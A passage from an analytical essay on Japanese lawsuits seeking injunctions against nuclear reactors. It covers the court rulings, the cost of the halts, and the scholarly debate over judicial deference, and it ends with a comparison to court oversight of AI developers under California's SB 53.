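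- **2026:** Residents lost over Genkai 3 and 4 in January, Ikata 3 in February, and Oi 3 and 4 in both May and July.

The courts gave fairly similar reasons for rejecting the injunctions. In the Kanazawa case, Judge Kazuaki Ono said the residents had shown only "abstract risks of nuclear plants", according to Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Injunctions against Mihama, Takahama Nuclear Reactors* (2025). The residents had pointed out that earthquakes elsewhere in Japan had shaken the ground harder than these reactors were designed to withstand, but the Fukui judges had answered that shaking depends heavily on local geology. In the February 2026 Ikata case, the court found that the magma beneath Mount Aso was not extensive and that a massive eruption was not imminent, according to Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor* (2026).

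The July case shows how slow ordinary lawsuits can be. Residents filed it in November 2012, and by the time they lost, the number of plaintiffs had grown from about 1,100 to more than 3,400, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant* (2026).

Judges also disagree about evacuation plans. Maeda treated a workable plan as a separate layer of protection that a plant needs even if its engineering is sound. In 2018 an appeal court in Takamatsu agreed that the plans around Ikata were inadequate but refused to stop the reactor, because evacuation was mainly the job of local governments. The judges in the Mihama cases dismissed the issue because residents had not first shown a concrete danger of an accident. Maeda's approach seems better suited to rare disasters, because people need an evacuation plan when an accident that nobody considered likely has happened.

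### What the halts cost

Kansai Electric said that keeping Takahama 3 and 4 shut down cost it about ¥300 million a day, or $2.9 million at the time. Over the 384 days of the Otsu order, that would come to roughly ¥115 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because Takahama 4 was already shut down when the order came and reactors regularly stop for inspections.

JAIF reports that running Ikata 3 improved Shikoku Electric's earnings by ¥3.5 billion a month, because the company burned less fuel in its other power stations. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) reports in *Hiroshima High Court's ruling suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant* that the company had planned to restart the reactor at the end of January 2018. The first order therefore stopped the reactor for about eight months longer than planned, which cost the company about ¥28 billion. The second order blocked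 a restart due on April 27, 2020 (The Japan Times, 2020), and cost the company about ¥37 billion over nearly 11 months, if the reactor would otherwise have run continuously.

At full power, Ikata 3 would have generated about 11 billion kilowatt-hours in those two periods. Fossil fuel power stations, which cause deadly air pollution, supplied much of the replacement electricity. Nobody seems to have estimated how many people the court-ordered halts harmed through this pollution. The harm would be hard to separate from that of the much larger shutdown after 2011, when inspections and the new approval process kept nearly all of Japan's reactors off for years. The first Takahama order probably did very little harm, since the NRA had not finished its own checks when the court issued it.

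These costs had little influence on the judges. In the Oi case, the Fukui court thought the law did not allow it even to weigh many people's lives against the price of electricity. The Osaka High Court, which lifted the second Takahama order, also held that a reactor's usefulness does not change how safe it must be. A judge using Posner's formula would have had to count the cost of a halt. The Fukui court's position is appealing when that cost is only money, but it doesn't address lives lost to air pollution.

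### Zero risk or deference

Supporters of the orders argue that the old regulator's failure gave judges good reason to check its successor's work. According to Kanehira, the legal scholar Otsuka argues that a civil suit exists to protect people's lives, not to review a licence, so a judge may stop a reactor that the NRA has approved. Otsuka adds that many of the NRA's detailed standards are internal guidelines or come from private bodies, so they do not bind the courts. But Otsuka thinks judges should be modest about replacing the regulator's judgment with their own. Kanehira writes that more scholars accept these civil suits than reject them.

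Takagi, the leading opponent among the scholars, asks what expert standards are for if judges, whom he calls representatives of laypeople, can override them using good sense. He also considers provisional dispositions an unsuitable way to stop a reactor. JAIF reports that Shunichi Tanaka, then chairman of the NRA, objected to the first Takahama order because the judges had put the water supply for the spent fuel pool in too low an earthquake-resistance class. Tanaka had often said that nuclear power is not absolutely safe, and he regretted that people misunderstood this as an admission instead of a reason to keep improving.

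Critics also accuse the judges of demanding zero risk. This is a fair description of the 2014 Oi judgment, which would have stopped the reactors if there was any chance at all of a concrete danger like the one at Fukushima, a test no reactor could pass. The Fukui judges had some support from the Supreme Court, which wrote in 1992 that licensing should ensure that such a disaster does not happen "by any chance". The accusation is less fair to the Otsu court, which expressly said it was not asking for zero risk, or to the judges in the first Ikata case, who applied the regulator's own volcano guide literally.

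Since the recent refusals, plaintiffs' lawyers have made the opposite complaint, that judges take the danger too lightly. In the briefing *Study Session on the Grounds of Appeal*, Nakagawa (2026), a lawyer for residents near Ikata, accuses some judges of adopting a new version of the "safety myth", the old belief that a serious accident could not happen in Japan. Nakagawa objects that a 484-page judgment spent only about two pages on the Fukushima accident. Page counts are a weak measure of how seriously a judge took the danger. After the Osaka High Court restored the NRA's approval of Oi, an editorial in the regional newspaper San-in Chuo Shimpo, *The Oi Lawsuit: Fears of a Revived Safety Myth*, expressed a similar worry.

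Kikuchi, writing as an engineer, blames both the judges and the power company. The Oi judges wrote with certainty about earthquake methods that specialists still disputed. In a case that appears to concern Sendai, residents warned that there were too few buses, that drivers might refuse to enter a contaminated area, and that evacuating everyone beyond 30 kilometres would take more than 30 hours on mostly single-lane roads. The company answered that the evacuation plan was concrete and reasonable but did not directly address the buses or the roads, and under the Ikata rule a judge can hold such an answer against a company.

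### From reactors to AI models

The reason for the Ikata rule applies well to AI, because developers hold most of the evidence a plaintiff would need. In the Excelsior case, the company had to prove safety only after the state had proved danger, whereas a Japanese court can require a company's evidence much earlier.

But the Japanese judges also had detailed public standards and a licensing record to examine. They could ask whether a company had looked for a nearby fault or, as the Hiroshima judges did, whether a site satisfied the volcano guide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a developer's safety plan under California's SB 53. If a developer promised in its plan not to train a model past a certain danger level without particular safeguards, a judge could check whether it had kept that promise. The developer writes its own plan, though, and a vague one would give the judge little to enforce.

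Reactors are also few, fixed in place and easy to switch off. Kansai Electric obeyed the Otsu order within a day, and it could hardly have run a large power station in secret. Nobody can copy a reactor and run it in another country, as people can with published model weights. Stopping one reactor also does not encourage a rival to build a riskier one.
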